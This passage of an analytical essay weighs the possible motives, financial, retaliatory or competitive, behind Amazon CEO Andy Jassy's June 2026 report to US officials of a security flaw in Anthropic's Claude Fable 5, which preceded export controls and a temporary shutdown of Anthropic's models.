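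The real loss must have been far smaller. AWS made only some of the sales and kept only part of the price. Older Claude models stayed available throughout, and AWS still earned money if customers who wanted something newer chose another developer's model on Bedrock. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and Mythos 5 had gone only to selected partners. Amazon later reported that customers spent more on Bedrock between April and June than in all earlier quarters combined.

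Nearly all of Amazon's financial risk therefore lay in the value of its Anthropic shares and in Anthropic's long-term ability to pay its bills, with lost sales a minor consideration.

### The planned listing

On 1 June, ten days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This is the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Because the announcement was public, Jassy almost certainly knew that Anthropic planned to list its shares.

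Amazon had a large financial interest in Anthropic going public. Until Anthropic listed, Amazon had no public market in which to sell its stake, and the stake's $185 billion value was an estimate based on what a limited group of investors had paid in May. A listing would also bring Anthropic new money, some of which it would spend on AWS.

Bad news can do more damage just before a listing than a year later. A listed company whose shares fall has already raised its money, but one still preparing to list may have to accept a lower price or wait. Anthropic said in its announcement that its offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. After the export controls, potential investors also had to consider that the government might take the company's main product off the market in an evening, and fixing Fable 5 could not remove that risk.

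In Jassy's defence, the draft submitted on 1 June was not going to lead to a share sale that month. The commission had to review it first, and Anthropic had not set a price or the number of shares. If Jassy expected the government to ask for a quick repair, he could reasonably have thought that investors would forget about it before they had to decide whether to buy.

The shutdown did little visible damage. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, more than in the first half of the year. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. Lichtenberg calculates that the shares Amazon held after the listing were worth about $161 billion at that price. The remaining notes would add about $128 billion. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew 39.3% in the July to September quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years.

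None of this was known in June, so it doesn't show that Jassy took only a small risk. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, but the listing might have gone very differently if it had kept them for six months. The later figures also don't prove that the shutdown cost nothing, since nobody knows what price Anthropic would have got without it.

### How much harm Jassy could have expected

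Serious harm followed the call within about a day, but the risk was less obvious on 11 June than it is in hindsight, because the shutdown had no precedent. Even so, the administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, so a cautious investor would have expected officials to make more of a security flaw at Anthropic than of the same flaw at another company.

The relevant cost is the one Jassy could have expected, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. If he saw a one in ten chance that his warning would knock 10% off Anthropic's valuation, the expected cost to Amazon would be about $1.9 billion. A one in a hundred chance of destroying Anthropic altogether would have about the same expected cost. These probabilities are invented, and Jassy is unlikely to have done any such sum before calling. But they show that the call could have been a tolerable risk for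 a company that earned $27.5 billion from its operations in a single quarter. If he thought a shutdown was probable, the expected cost was many times higher.

Keeping quiet about the flaw also carried financial risks for Amazon. If criminals had used it in an attack, and it later emerged that Amazon had known about it, Amazon would have faced hard questions as Anthropic's investor, its host and a seller of its models. Anthropic's valuation would probably have fallen too.

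Amazon's stake in Anthropic did give it a reason to tell only Anthropic, at least at first. Only Anthropic could fix Fable 5, and a private fix would have protected both the public and Amazon's stake. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon had already notified Anthropic when Jassy spoke to the White House. That leaves the fairly narrow question of why he also told the government, and why so soon.

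One possible answer is that Amazon had little formal power over Anthropic. Amazon's shares carry no vote, and Anthropic's founders control the company together with a trust set up to protect its public mission. If Anthropic had dismissed the finding, Amazon could not have used its shareholding to force a change. But Amazon still had plenty of informal influence as a supplier and major backer, and nobody has reported that Anthropic rejected the finding before Jassy raised it with the White House.

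### What counts as a reason

It is hard to dispute that a chief executive does not knowingly harm his own company's investment without a reason, mostly because the claim rules out so little. The reason could be spite or public duty, for example. The claim also applies to Jassy only if he foresaw the harm. If he didn't, he needed no special motive to accept it, and his actions are much less puzzling.

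Amazon also had interests that conflicted with its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once, and warns of conflicts of interest. Amazon had also invested in OpenAI, and Anthropic had signed large deals with Google and SpaceX. AWS alone made $16.6 billion in operating income between April and June. A chief executive might sensibly accept some risk to a holding worth 6% to 9% of Amazon to protect the rest of the company.

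How strong a motive Jassy needed therefore depends on what he expected to happen. If he expected Bessent to ask Anthropic for a repair, a fairly ordinary motive would be enough, such as wanting to help or not wanting to be caught hiding a flaw. If he expected the government to take Fable 5 offline, he needed a motive that was worth billions of dollars to Amazon or that made him indifferent to the loss. Retaliation would be especially expensive, because Amazon itself would bear roughly a fifth of any severe damage it did to Anthropic.

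## Gizmodo's argument that Amazon was answering Anthropic's deals with rivals

AJ Dellinger suggested in Gizmodo that anger could explain why Jassy accepted a risk to Amazon's own investment. Gizmodo published the article on the morning of 22 June 2026, ten days after the export-control order, when both models were still offline.

Dellinger begins with the same puzzle and answers that Anthropic took Amazon's money and then went looking for other partners. The piece compares the partnership to dating, with Amazon as the one who thought it was serious. Dellinger doubts that Amazon wanted to weaken a competitor, since it hardly competes with Anthropic and has a lot invested in its success. Amazon does compete with Google, since both design AI chips and want Anthropic to use them. The article ends by suggesting that Amazon may have been firing a "warning shot" at Anthropic.

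Dellinger relied on the *Wall Street Journal* for the account of the call. The passage of that report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models* contains nothing about resentment. The *Journal*'s reporters mention only that technology executives were in regular touch with the administration about powerful AI, which makes the conversation look fairly routine.

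Dellinger also leaves out Herrera and Nolan's account, published four days earlier, that Jassy raised the flaw during a call scheduled for another purpose. Colliander (2026) retold it for Swedish readers on 19 June in *Ett telefonsamtal från största investeraren utlöste Anthropics kris*, writing that Jassy "happened" to have a call booked with the White House. This account makes a planned reprisal seem less likely, but Colliander took it from Herrera and Nolan, so both reports rest on the same two sources familiar with Amazon.

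### Errors in the article

The government's order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Dellinger writes that the government locked Fable 5 down for anyone outside the country. The mistake may come from the *Journal*, which described the order as halting all foreign use.

This correction makes the puzzle harder. In Dellinger's version, AWS could have kept selling Fable 5 to its American customers, but in fact it could not sell the model to anyone. If Jassy meant to punish Anthropic, he also cut off his own customers, though he may not have expected that.

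Dellinger inflates Amazon's April investment to $25 billion and does not mention what Amazon got in return, Anthropic's pledge of more than $100 billion to AWS, which Fortune (2026) had reported in early June. Dellinger closes by joking that Anthropic should remember who is paying for dinner, but on those figures Anthropic had agreed to pay Amazon more than Amazon was investing in Anthropic.

### Petty, vindictive or pragmatic

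The three words appear under the headline, and Dellinger never defines them or returns to them. An act is petty if the grievance behind it is too small to justify it, vindictive if the person means to hurt somebody in return for an injury, and pragmatic if the person expects to gain something from it.

An act can easily be both petty and vindictive, as when a man ruins his own business to get back at a neighbour over a parking space. A pragmatic act need not involve any ill will. If Jassy called Bessent because he wanted officials to think well of Amazon, the call was pragmatic and had nothing to do with Anthropic's deals with Google.

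Dellinger's "warning shot" mixes revenge with calculation. A warning is worth giving only if it might change what the other side does, while someone who wants revenge will strike even if it changes nothing. One way to tell which motive drove Jassy is to ask whether he would still have called if he had known that Anthropic would keep signing deals with Amazon's rivals regardless. If so, he was being vindictive. If not, he was trying to influence Anthropic, and the call was pragmatic, even if hostile.

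The two versions also differ in what Jassy would have expected to happen. If the call was a warning, he presumably thought it would scare Anthropic and cause an awkward week of repairs, and the worldwide shutdown was an accident. If it was revenge, he would have to have expected real damage.

To take Amazon's move as a warning, Anthropic would also have had to know that Amazon had gone to the government, and that it had done so because of Anthropic's deals with Google and SpaceX. The press reported Amazon's approach to the government within two days. Nobody has reported that Amazon conveyed such a motive, publicly or privately, and its only public statement was about governments seeking its advice on security. Anthropic's leaders could have guessed the motive, as Dellinger did.

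### The argument in steps

Dellinger does not set out the argument formally, but it needs five claims.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| In April 2026 Amazon put more money into Anthropic | Reporting, though Dellinger overstates the sum |
| Within a month Anthropic committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and rented SpaceX's Colossus data centre | Reporting: one unnamed source for the Google sum, Anthropic's own announcement for SpaceX |
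| Amazon resented those deals | Dellinger's inference |
| Jassy knew that his call could hurt Anthropic | An assumption that Dellinger does not state |
| He made the call partly for that reason | Dellinger's inference, offered as a possibility |

The reporting covers only what the companies bought and sold, so any claim about how Amazon or Jassy felt is guesswork. Dellinger is fairly open about this, writing that the deals "surely" did not thrill Amazon and that the company "may" have been sending a message. In the main accounts of Jassy's calls, nobody at Amazon, named or unnamed, complains about Google or SpaceX.

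The inference still has some value. Executives rarely tell reporters that they are acting out of spite, so we wouldn't expect much direct evidence even if Dellinger were right. But with little direct evidence, the explanation depends on how likely Amazon was to resent the deals and whether calling the treasury secretary was a sensible way to respond to them.

### The Google and SpaceX deals

Both deals were real. Sri Muppidi, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported the Google commitment in The Information on 5 May, and Reuters noted that the figure of $200 billion over five years came from one person with knowledge of the matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* put the commitment at more than 40% of the future cloud revenue Google had under contract.

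Dellinger's "less than a month" is the time between Amazon's investment and a May news story about Google's deal with Anthropic. Google had already announced in April that it would supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of computing capacity, and the May story only added the price. The Amazon and Google agreements date from the same month, and companies do not negotiate contracts of that size in a few days. Amazon's negotiators probably found out whether Anthropic was also talking to Google before they invested another $5 billion.

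Anthropic's listing documents later allowed a partial check on the $200 billion figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported on 2 November that the company owed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Because these are minimums, they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier figure. They do make Amazon look less like a partner passed over for a rival. Its guaranteed income from Anthropic was only about a tenth smaller than Google's, although Amazon will receive it over ten years.

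The SpaceX deal is easier to confirm. Ami Vora, Anthropic's head of product, announced it at the company's developer conference on 6 May, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected to be able to use it within the month. SpaceX disclosed the price when it filed to go public. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports it as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed.

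Based on figures from the spring, Anthropic had promised AWS an average of about $10 billion a year, less than the $15 billion a year it had promised SpaceX. If The Information's source was right, it had promised Google an average of $40 billion a year. Jassy could have known all of this by 11 June, because SpaceX's filing was public before its shares began trading on 12 June.

Dellinger could have said more about SpaceX. Amazon is building a satellite internet network called Leo. It had nearly 400 satellites in July, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, and had yet to start service. SpaceX already runs the dominant network, Starlink, so Anthropic's rent would help fund a company that competes with Amazon outside AI.

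But the simplest reason for both deals is that Anthropic had run short of computing power. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it had been rationing access to its products. Developers were complaining about usage caps, some of which the company lifted on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also describes the company scrambling to meet demand it hadn't expected. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) suggested the same explanation the morning after the Google report.

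Amazon's executives knew this market as well as anyone, so they are unlikely to have seen Anthropic's deals with rivals as a snub when a shortage explained them. They could still have been annoyed to see a major customer take business to competitors.

### How Anthropic treats its other partners

To support the idea that Anthropic wronged Amazon, Dellinger cites a report in The Information about Anthropic's habit of partnering with companies and then betraying them. This is most likely *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, which appeared around 11 June. The complaints in it are serious, but they come from a different kind of partner from Amazon.

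According to The Decoder's summary of the report in *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic asked design software companies such as Figma and Canva to be launch partners for its own design tool. Shortly before the release, it added so many features that the tool competed directly with their products. Figma pulled out, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, later said publicly that Anthropic was "not consistently candid". Cursor, which sells a coding tool built partly on Anthropic's models, had faced a similar problem a year earlier when Anthropic launched Claude Code.

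These companies are Anthropic's customers and now face competition from it, whereas Amazon is a supplier whose supposed grievance was that Anthropic had also bought from others. The summary includes no complaint from a cloud supplier or an investor in Anthropic. It does quote an investor, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but his stake is in Cursor.

The report does show that Anthropic's leaders were willing to surprise a partner when they saw an advantage in it. Amazon would have had more reason to resent Anthropic for hiding the Google or SpaceX talks than for the deals themselves, but nobody has reported that Anthropic hid them.

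### Trainium against TPU

Dellinger's case is strongest on chips. Nvidia sells most of the processors that AI companies use, at prices its customers would like to avoid. Amazon designs an alternative called Trainium, and Google designs one called the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Both companies rent out their chips through their clouds, and Google had begun to make TPUs more widely available.

In this contest, a customer like Anthropic brings a chipmaker more than revenue. When a leading lab trains its models on a new chip, other buyers take that as evidence that the chip works. The lab's engineers also write software for the chip and find its faults, which makes it easier for the next customer to adopt. So Anthropic's huge order from Google helped establish the main alternative to Trainium while Amazon was trying to build up its own chip business.

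Jassy cared about that business. In July he put its annualised revenue at more than $25 billion and, asked whether Amazon would sell Trainium chips outside its own cloud, said there was "a real chance" of it. Google's success probably bothered somebody at Amazon. Reuters reported that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose about 2% in late trading after the $200 billion story, and that Alphabet was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, more than the $25 billion Amazon had offered in April.

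But Anthropic had never promised to use only Amazon's chips. DataCentreNews UK, in its report on the SpaceX deal, described the company as running on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia processors, and listed earlier agreements for $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50 billion of data centres with Fluidstack. When Amazon invested in April, Anthropic was already openly using several suppliers. Amazon also worked with more than one AI company, as it had invested in OpenAI and sold its models too.

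A call to Bessent also probably would not have helped Trainium. Weakening Fable 5's reputation would not move any of Anthropic's work from Google's chips to Amazon's. Anthropic had to pay Google a minimum amount whether or not it used the capacity, so a brief drop in demand would not have ended the agreement. Lasting damage to Anthropic would have hurt Amazon as well as Google, since both were its investors and suppliers.

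Amazon also had more to lose as an owner of Anthropic than it could win back as a supplier. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, identifies the stake as Amazon's biggest payoff from the relationship and reports that Amazon valued it at $190.4 billion in June. If the warning had led Anthropic to give AWS an extra $10 billion of business a year, Amazon would have earned about $4 billion a year from it at AWS's overall profit margin of 39.4%, which is probably generous for AI work. At that rate, Amazon would have needed nearly five years to make up for a 10% fall in the value of its stake. Retaliation therefore looks like a poor business decision unless Jassy thought a fall of that size was unlikely or was too angry to care.

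### Whether the timing helps Dellinger

Jassy spoke to Bessent five weeks after the Google and SpaceX stories. That timing makes the conversation look like a response to something that had hurt Amazon.

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June explains the date of the call much better. Amazon's researchers could hardly have reported a flaw in the public model before it was released, and Jassy was discussing the flaw with officials two days after the release. Dellinger could reply that Amazon had held a grievance since May and the flaw gave it an opportunity to act. That fits the dates, as does every other explanation of the call.

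The five-week gap is also less striking because Anthropic signed such deals often. The Information counted $517 billion worth in eleven months. If Amazon had found a flaw in one of Anthropic's models at any other point that year, a commentator could probably have linked it to a recent deal with a rival.

Amazon's investment in May is weak evidence against a growing grudge. It put another $5 billion into Anthropic in that month's funding round, the same month the price of the Google deal and the SpaceX lease became public. An aggrieved partner would be unlikely to do that by choice, but Amazon may have had no choice, because some of its later payments depended on milestones.

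### AWS's shortage of capacity

Dellinger assumes that Anthropic's deals did Amazon some practical harm, because AWS was adding servers "presumably meant to power Claude". The harm would have been real if those servers had then gone unused.

Jassy's remarks to investors on 30 July suggest that Anthropic's deals with rivals would not have left AWS short of demand. Amazon had just raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, mostly because memory had become more expensive. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, quotes him as saying that even so, AWS would not "have enough capacity to meet all the demand we have in 2026". He expected the same in 2027 and called existing demand for 2028 "striking". AWS had $496 billion of future revenue under contract. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum would be about 22% of that, if Amazon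 included all of it in the total.

With demand at that level, AWS could rent to other customers any machines Anthropic did not want. The shortage may even be part of why Anthropic went elsewhere. Anthropic needed hundreds of megawatts within weeks, which a cloud company that was turning customers away could not easily have supplied. SpaceX had a finished data centre to spare because, Elon Musk said at the time, it had already moved its own AI training to a newer one.

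Sean points out that under the contract, Anthropic pays its guaranteed minimum only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity. To earn more from Anthropic in 2026, AWS had to finish data centres faster, and scaring Anthropic away from Google would not have helped.

Jassy's claim of a shortage is limited evidence for three reasons. First, he was speaking seven weeks after the call, to investors who like to hear that demand exceeds supply, so he had an incentive to play up the shortage, although his claim fits AWS's growth of 37% that quarter. Second, he was describing AWS as a whole, and Amazon could have a general shortage and still want one particular customer to use more Trainium. Third, Google's capacity was not due to start until 2027, with payments spread over five years, so much of that work would fall after the period in which Jassy was confident of a shortage, and Amazon may have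 been thinking as far ahead as 2030.

The shortage therefore weakens the claim that Anthropic's deals cost Amazon money in the near term, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that Amazon minded losing ground to Google over the next decade. Dellinger's argument is stronger in that second form, but a long-term strategic worry fits poorly with a sudden call to the treasury secretary about a two-day-old model.

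### Other ways to press Anthropic

If Jassy wanted Anthropic to be more loyal, he had easier ways to press for it. He could have complained to Amodei privately or bargained over the rest of the $20 billion, at least where the milestones left Amazon some discretion. The shortage of computing power also put him in a strong position, because AWS had to decide which customers would get new capacity first. Anthropic had a contract for some of that capacity, but it kept running out and would soon want more than the contract provided. Amazon could have offered the next data centre to OpenAI as an implicit warning to Anthropic.

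All of these would have been proportionate, and Amazon could have stopped as soon as it got what it wanted. But once Jassy had told Bessent about the flaw, he could not limit the government's response or call it off, and officials were already on bad terms with Anthropic. Bringing them into a dispute about chip orders would have been a reckless way to negotiate.

A defender of Dellinger could reasonably reply that commercial pressure would have been obvious, might have breached a contract, and could have ended up in the risk warnings Anthropic had to write for its listing. A report about a security flaw looks like public duty and is hard to object to, which makes it a good way to hurt a partner without taking the blame. But it is a poor way to send a warning, because the better Jassy hid his motive, the less Anthropic could learn from the report.

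The details of the call also fit poorly with covert retaliation. Jassy reportedly notified Anthropic first and brought up other labs' models, which someone without a grudge would do as a matter of course, though someone seeking revenge might do the same to hide his motive.

A weaker version of Dellinger's idea is more plausible. Jassy may have had an ordinary reason to mention the flaw, such as a question from officials or a real worry about it, while resentment over the events of the spring may have made him less inclined to protect Anthropic. A chief executive on warmer terms with a partner might have given it a week to fix the problem first. Nobody outside Amazon could easily test this explanation, and "vindictive" would be the wrong word for it, because Jassy would not have been trying to hurt anyone.

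### The two companies after June

Relations between the companies did not sour publicly, though one might expect them to have done so if Jassy had acted out of spite. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it had spent two weeks reviewing the finding with Amazon and others, and it did not criticise Amazon for going to officials. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that Anthropic was also restoring access on the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds.

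Amazon also joined the group that began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. If that is right, Amazon's own finding would get a low score for added ability under the standard it was helping to write. Joining the group looks conciliatory, though Amazon would have attracted attention by staying away, since Microsoft, Google and other partners were taking part.

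At the end of July, Amazon was also still selling Anthropic's models through Bedrock and advertising Anthropic's multiyear commitment to Trainium. But Jassy stressed that customers wanted choice. "It's not just Anthropic; it's not just OpenAI," he said of demand on Bedrock, and he predicted that no single model would "rule the world". These remarks are weak evidence that Amazon had cooled toward Anthropic, because a company that sells many developers' models would say the same thing anyway.

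If Jassy's call was a warning about buying from Amazon's rivals, Anthropic did not heed it. By late October its filing listed more than $750 billion of computing deals, and Bishop reported that more of the money was going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) described Anthropic as SpaceX's biggest customer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the filing also revealed plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centres. That could eventually make it less dependent on all cloud companies, including Amazon.

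None of this shows much about what Jassy wanted in June, because both companies would probably have behaved much the same way whether he had acted out of spite, out of concern about security, or by accident. They had signed a ten-year contract in April, and neither could abandon it over a quarrel. Amazon owned a large share of Anthropic and stood to gain from a successful listing. Anthropic needed AWS's machines and had to reassure investors that its suppliers were reliable, so it had good reason to keep quiet even if its leaders were furious.

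Dellinger's theory even predicts some of the cooperation. A partner who meant to give a warning would want the relationship to continue on better terms, and so would be friendly afterwards. A partner who took revenge and then regretted what it lost by doing so would be friendly too.

Anthropic's later deals are slightly more informative, because they gave Amazon new reasons to retaliate. If Amazon went to the government in the spring because of Anthropic's deals with Google and SpaceX, it had at least as much cause to go again by the autumn, when Anthropic was spending even more with both companies. No second complaint to Washington has come to light, though one would have been much better evidence of a grudge than anything in Dellinger's article.

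## Competition between Amazon and Anthropic as a motive

Dellinger rejected, in a few sentences, the idea that Amazon wanted to hold back a competitor. Other writers took it more seriously, and the two companies sell some of the same things. But competition explains Jassy's call only if Amazon had a product or an investment that would gain from trouble at Anthropic, and if that gain justified risking a stake worth about $185 billion.

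### Amazon's own models

Amazon introduced the first of its Nova AI models in December 2024. It offers them to businesses through Bedrock, where it also sells Claude. Nova therefore competes directly with Claude, but it was a weak rival in mid-2026.

*Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis, who had run Amazon's AI development since December 2025, as saying that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and reports that he hoped to close the gap in a year. The article appeared on 17 June, when Fable 5 had been offline for five days. A company hoping to win over Anthropic's stranded customers would be unlikely to tell them that week that its own models were worse.

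By late July Amazon was abandoning most of its Nova AI models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, lists the high-end Premier and Omni models, a video generator and an image generator among those being dropped. Amazon no longer develops these models, but existing customers can keep using them, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that the money and computing power are going to a research group under Pieter Abbeel, which is building a single frontier model that Amazon was expected to present in the autumn.

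Jassy presumably knew in June how far behind Nova was. He could still have wanted to slow the leader down while Abbeel's group caught up, but DeSantis expected closing the gap to take a year, so a few weeks' interruption would have made little difference. Amazon also does not seem to need the best model. When an analyst asked Jassy about this in July, he said that an in-house frontier model would give Amazon more control over the cost of its consumer applications and help lower costs for AWS customers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*. A cheaper in-house model might well replace Claude for some work, whether or not Fable 5 was on sale.

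### Coding tools and security agents

Amazon had a better position in coding. Its coding agent, Kiro, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and works from a written specification of what the software should do. Amazon said in July that Kiro's usage had tripled in a quarter and that Kiro was up to 50% more cost-effective than unnamed alternatives. It did not say how many users Kiro had, so the tripling may have started from a low base. The shutdown covered only the last eighteen days of that quarter, and programmers could still use older Claude models during it, so it probably explains little of the growth.

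Dellinger suggested that the two companies compete in security. Anthropic had built much of its marketing around its models' ability to find software flaws. Amazon has agents for shopping, office work and call centres, so Gizmodo exaggerates in describing its move into AI agents as "all about spotting and patching vulnerabilities", but it did have one such product, AWS Continuum, which was still in preview in July. Continuum takes a company's backlog of known flaws, scans its code for more, ranks them by how much they matter to that business, tests them in an isolated environment and recommends fixes.

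Continuum is an odd reason for Amazon to attack Anthropic, because it relies on other companies' frontier models. Amazon has not named the models, but Anthropic's are obvious candidates, and a service that finds flaws improves as its models do. Any restriction on what frontier models may do in cybersecurity would therefore hurt Continuum too. A small example is the classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back on sale, which interrupts harmless coding work more often.

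Shutting down Fable 5 would also have done little to protect Continuum from competition, because the model's safeguards blocked most security work and few companies could have used it instead. Mythos 5 was the stronger competitor, but few firms had it, and Amazon, an early Mythos partner, may itself have lost a tool in the shutdown.

Dellinger doubted that Amazon expected to gain entry to the market by "blocking Anthropic for a little while". That seems right, because businesses take months to choose a security supplier and Amazon had little to sell them in June.

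### The commentators who suspected competition

Jak Connor, an editor at the technology news site TweakTown, makes the competition argument most clearly in *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*. Connor argues that business partners do not usually try to squash the launch of a partner's best product unless they are making a competing one, "which Amazon is". The article cites as evidence Amazon's Nova models and its investment in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

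Connor also mentions that Amazon's agreement with Anthropic lets Amazon consult Anthropic's managers and raise concerns about significant business issues. The article makes little of this, but it supports the argument better than Nova does, because it means Jassy did not need the government merely to get Anthropic's attention. However, that right did not oblige Anthropic to act on Amazon's concerns, and Amazon had reportedly already told Anthropic about the flaw.

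*Investor and Informant*, from the anonymous newsletter aicentral, adds that the export controls did not affect the competing models on Bedrock. That is true, but most of the leading ones belong to other developers. AWS earns a fee on those models much as it does on Claude, so it had no obvious reason to prefer that customers buy one over another.

Both writers argue from what Amazon owned and sold. Neither cites anyone at Amazon who wanted Fable 5 off the market.

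### What Amazon had invested in OpenAI

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That is twice the $25 billion it offered Anthropic in April and looks like a strong reason to favour Anthropic's rival, but most of the money was conditional. OpenAI (2026) said Amazon would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. Luke James reports on the technology site Tom's Hardware that the condition was either a stock market listing or a breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Neither had happened by June.

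OpenAI in turn expanded its existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. It also made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. The two companies agreed to develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's own consumer products.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
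|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment by June 2026 | $13–18 billion | $15 billion |
| Further investment agreed, with conditions | Up to $15–20 billion | $35 billion |
| Amazon's approximate holding | 19% | Just under 2% |
| Promised spending on AWS | At least $110 billion | $138 billion |
| Computing capacity from Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, including Trainium | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium |
| Outside clouds selling its products | AWS, Google and Microsoft | AWS only, for Frontier |

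Amazon held roughly 1.8% of OpenAI. This estimate assumes that Amazon's shares were still worth about what it had paid, and it uses a private-market valuation of $818.5 billion for OpenAI in late June, cited by Malik (2026) in *'SPAC King' Chamath Palihapitiya Says Frontier AI Labs Created A 'Total F***ing*.

Connor counts Amazon's investment in OpenAI as $2 billion larger than its investment in Anthropic. That was correct on the figures then public, but it compares what Amazon paid rather than what it owned. Amazon had invested in Anthropic early and at a low price, so a similar sum had bought it a share roughly ten times as large as its share of OpenAI. For every $100 of value that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would have lost about $19 and gained about $2. OpenAI's value would have had to rise by about $1 trillion, more than doubling, to offset Amazon's loss from a 10% fall in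 Anthropic's value. Even if Amazon had already invested the full $50 billion, its stake in OpenAI would have been about 6%, still far too small for Amazon to profit from such a shift.

AWS's relationship with OpenAI did protect it against trouble at Anthropic. If Anthropic had faltered, AWS could have offered OpenAI the Trainium machines that Anthropic no longer needed and sold OpenAI's models to customers who gave up on Claude. It might even have gained business, because a company that bought Claude through Google's cloud and then switched to OpenAI's Frontier would have had to get it from OpenAI directly or from AWS. This is the most plausible commercial gain in the competition argument, but it depends on large companies changing suppliers, which few would do over an outage of less than three weeks.

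The investment in OpenAI therefore made a setback at Anthropic somewhat less costly for Amazon, but not profitable. Jassy may also have been less nervous about upsetting Anthropic, since AWS no longer depended on one leading lab. That would not mean he wanted Anthropic to suffer a setback.

### Who gained from the shutdown

OpenAI seemed the obvious winner at first. An official told Axios that the government saw no comparable threat in other models, so OpenAI could keep selling those it already had on the market. But the official added that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

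OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was soon delayed too. It was still on hold when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and Axios reported that OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government about releasing it. OpenAI could not see what Anthropic was discussing with the White House, so it could not easily learn from Anthropic's experience. For part of July, Anthropic was selling its newest model, even though Jassy had reported the company, while OpenAI, in which Amazon had also invested, was waiting for permission. By the end of the month, AWS was offering GPT-5.6 on Bedrock.

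Jassy could not have known on 11 June that this would happen, so the delay does not rule out that he hoped to help OpenAI and failed. But a flaw in one lab's safeguards was always likely to make officials look harder at the next powerful model, whoever built it. Herrera and Nolan also report a broad warning about every lab, which would have been a strange way to help OpenAI.

Private investors do not seem to have moved their money from Anthropic to OpenAI. On 23 June, while both Anthropic models were still offline, Malik gave Anthropic's private-market valuation as $1.02 trillion, above the $965 billion of its May funding round. Such estimates can lag behind events, but they show no sign that OpenAI was benefiting at Anthropic's expense.

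The order more clearly benefited two Chinese labs. Within a day of it, Zhipu announced a new model, GLM-5.2, under a licence that lets anyone download and use it, and Moonshot released a coding model. aicentral reports that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% the following Monday and closed up 33%. Zhipu must have had the model ready before the order, since one of that size takes more than a day to train, but the company took advantage of the order by presenting it as proof that customers abroad could not rely on American AI.

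That message was bad for Amazon because AWS sells American models to businesses all over the world. A customer in Germany or Japan who feared losing access overnight had reason to worry about GPT as well as Claude. A downloaded model avoids the problem because no government can withdraw it, and the customer does not have to run it on AWS.

A spokesperson confirmed that the cutoff had affected AWS too, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic*. The lost sales were small, but Amazon had no product of its own that could recover them.

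Anthropic does not appear to have treated Amazon as a rival afterwards. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI, among its first partners for the common scale for rating jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) took the omission as a possible sign of distrust between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether Amazon gained from general alarm

A broader version of the competition argument, which does not depend on Fable 5 losing customers, is that public distrust of the AI labs would benefit the big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued this on the *All-In* podcast in June. As Malik summarises him, these companies could persuade governments that AI needs tight controls, such as identity checks on customers, monitoring and audit trails. Only a handful of large firms could meet such requirements at scale, so smaller AI providers and newer cloud companies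 would struggle to compete.

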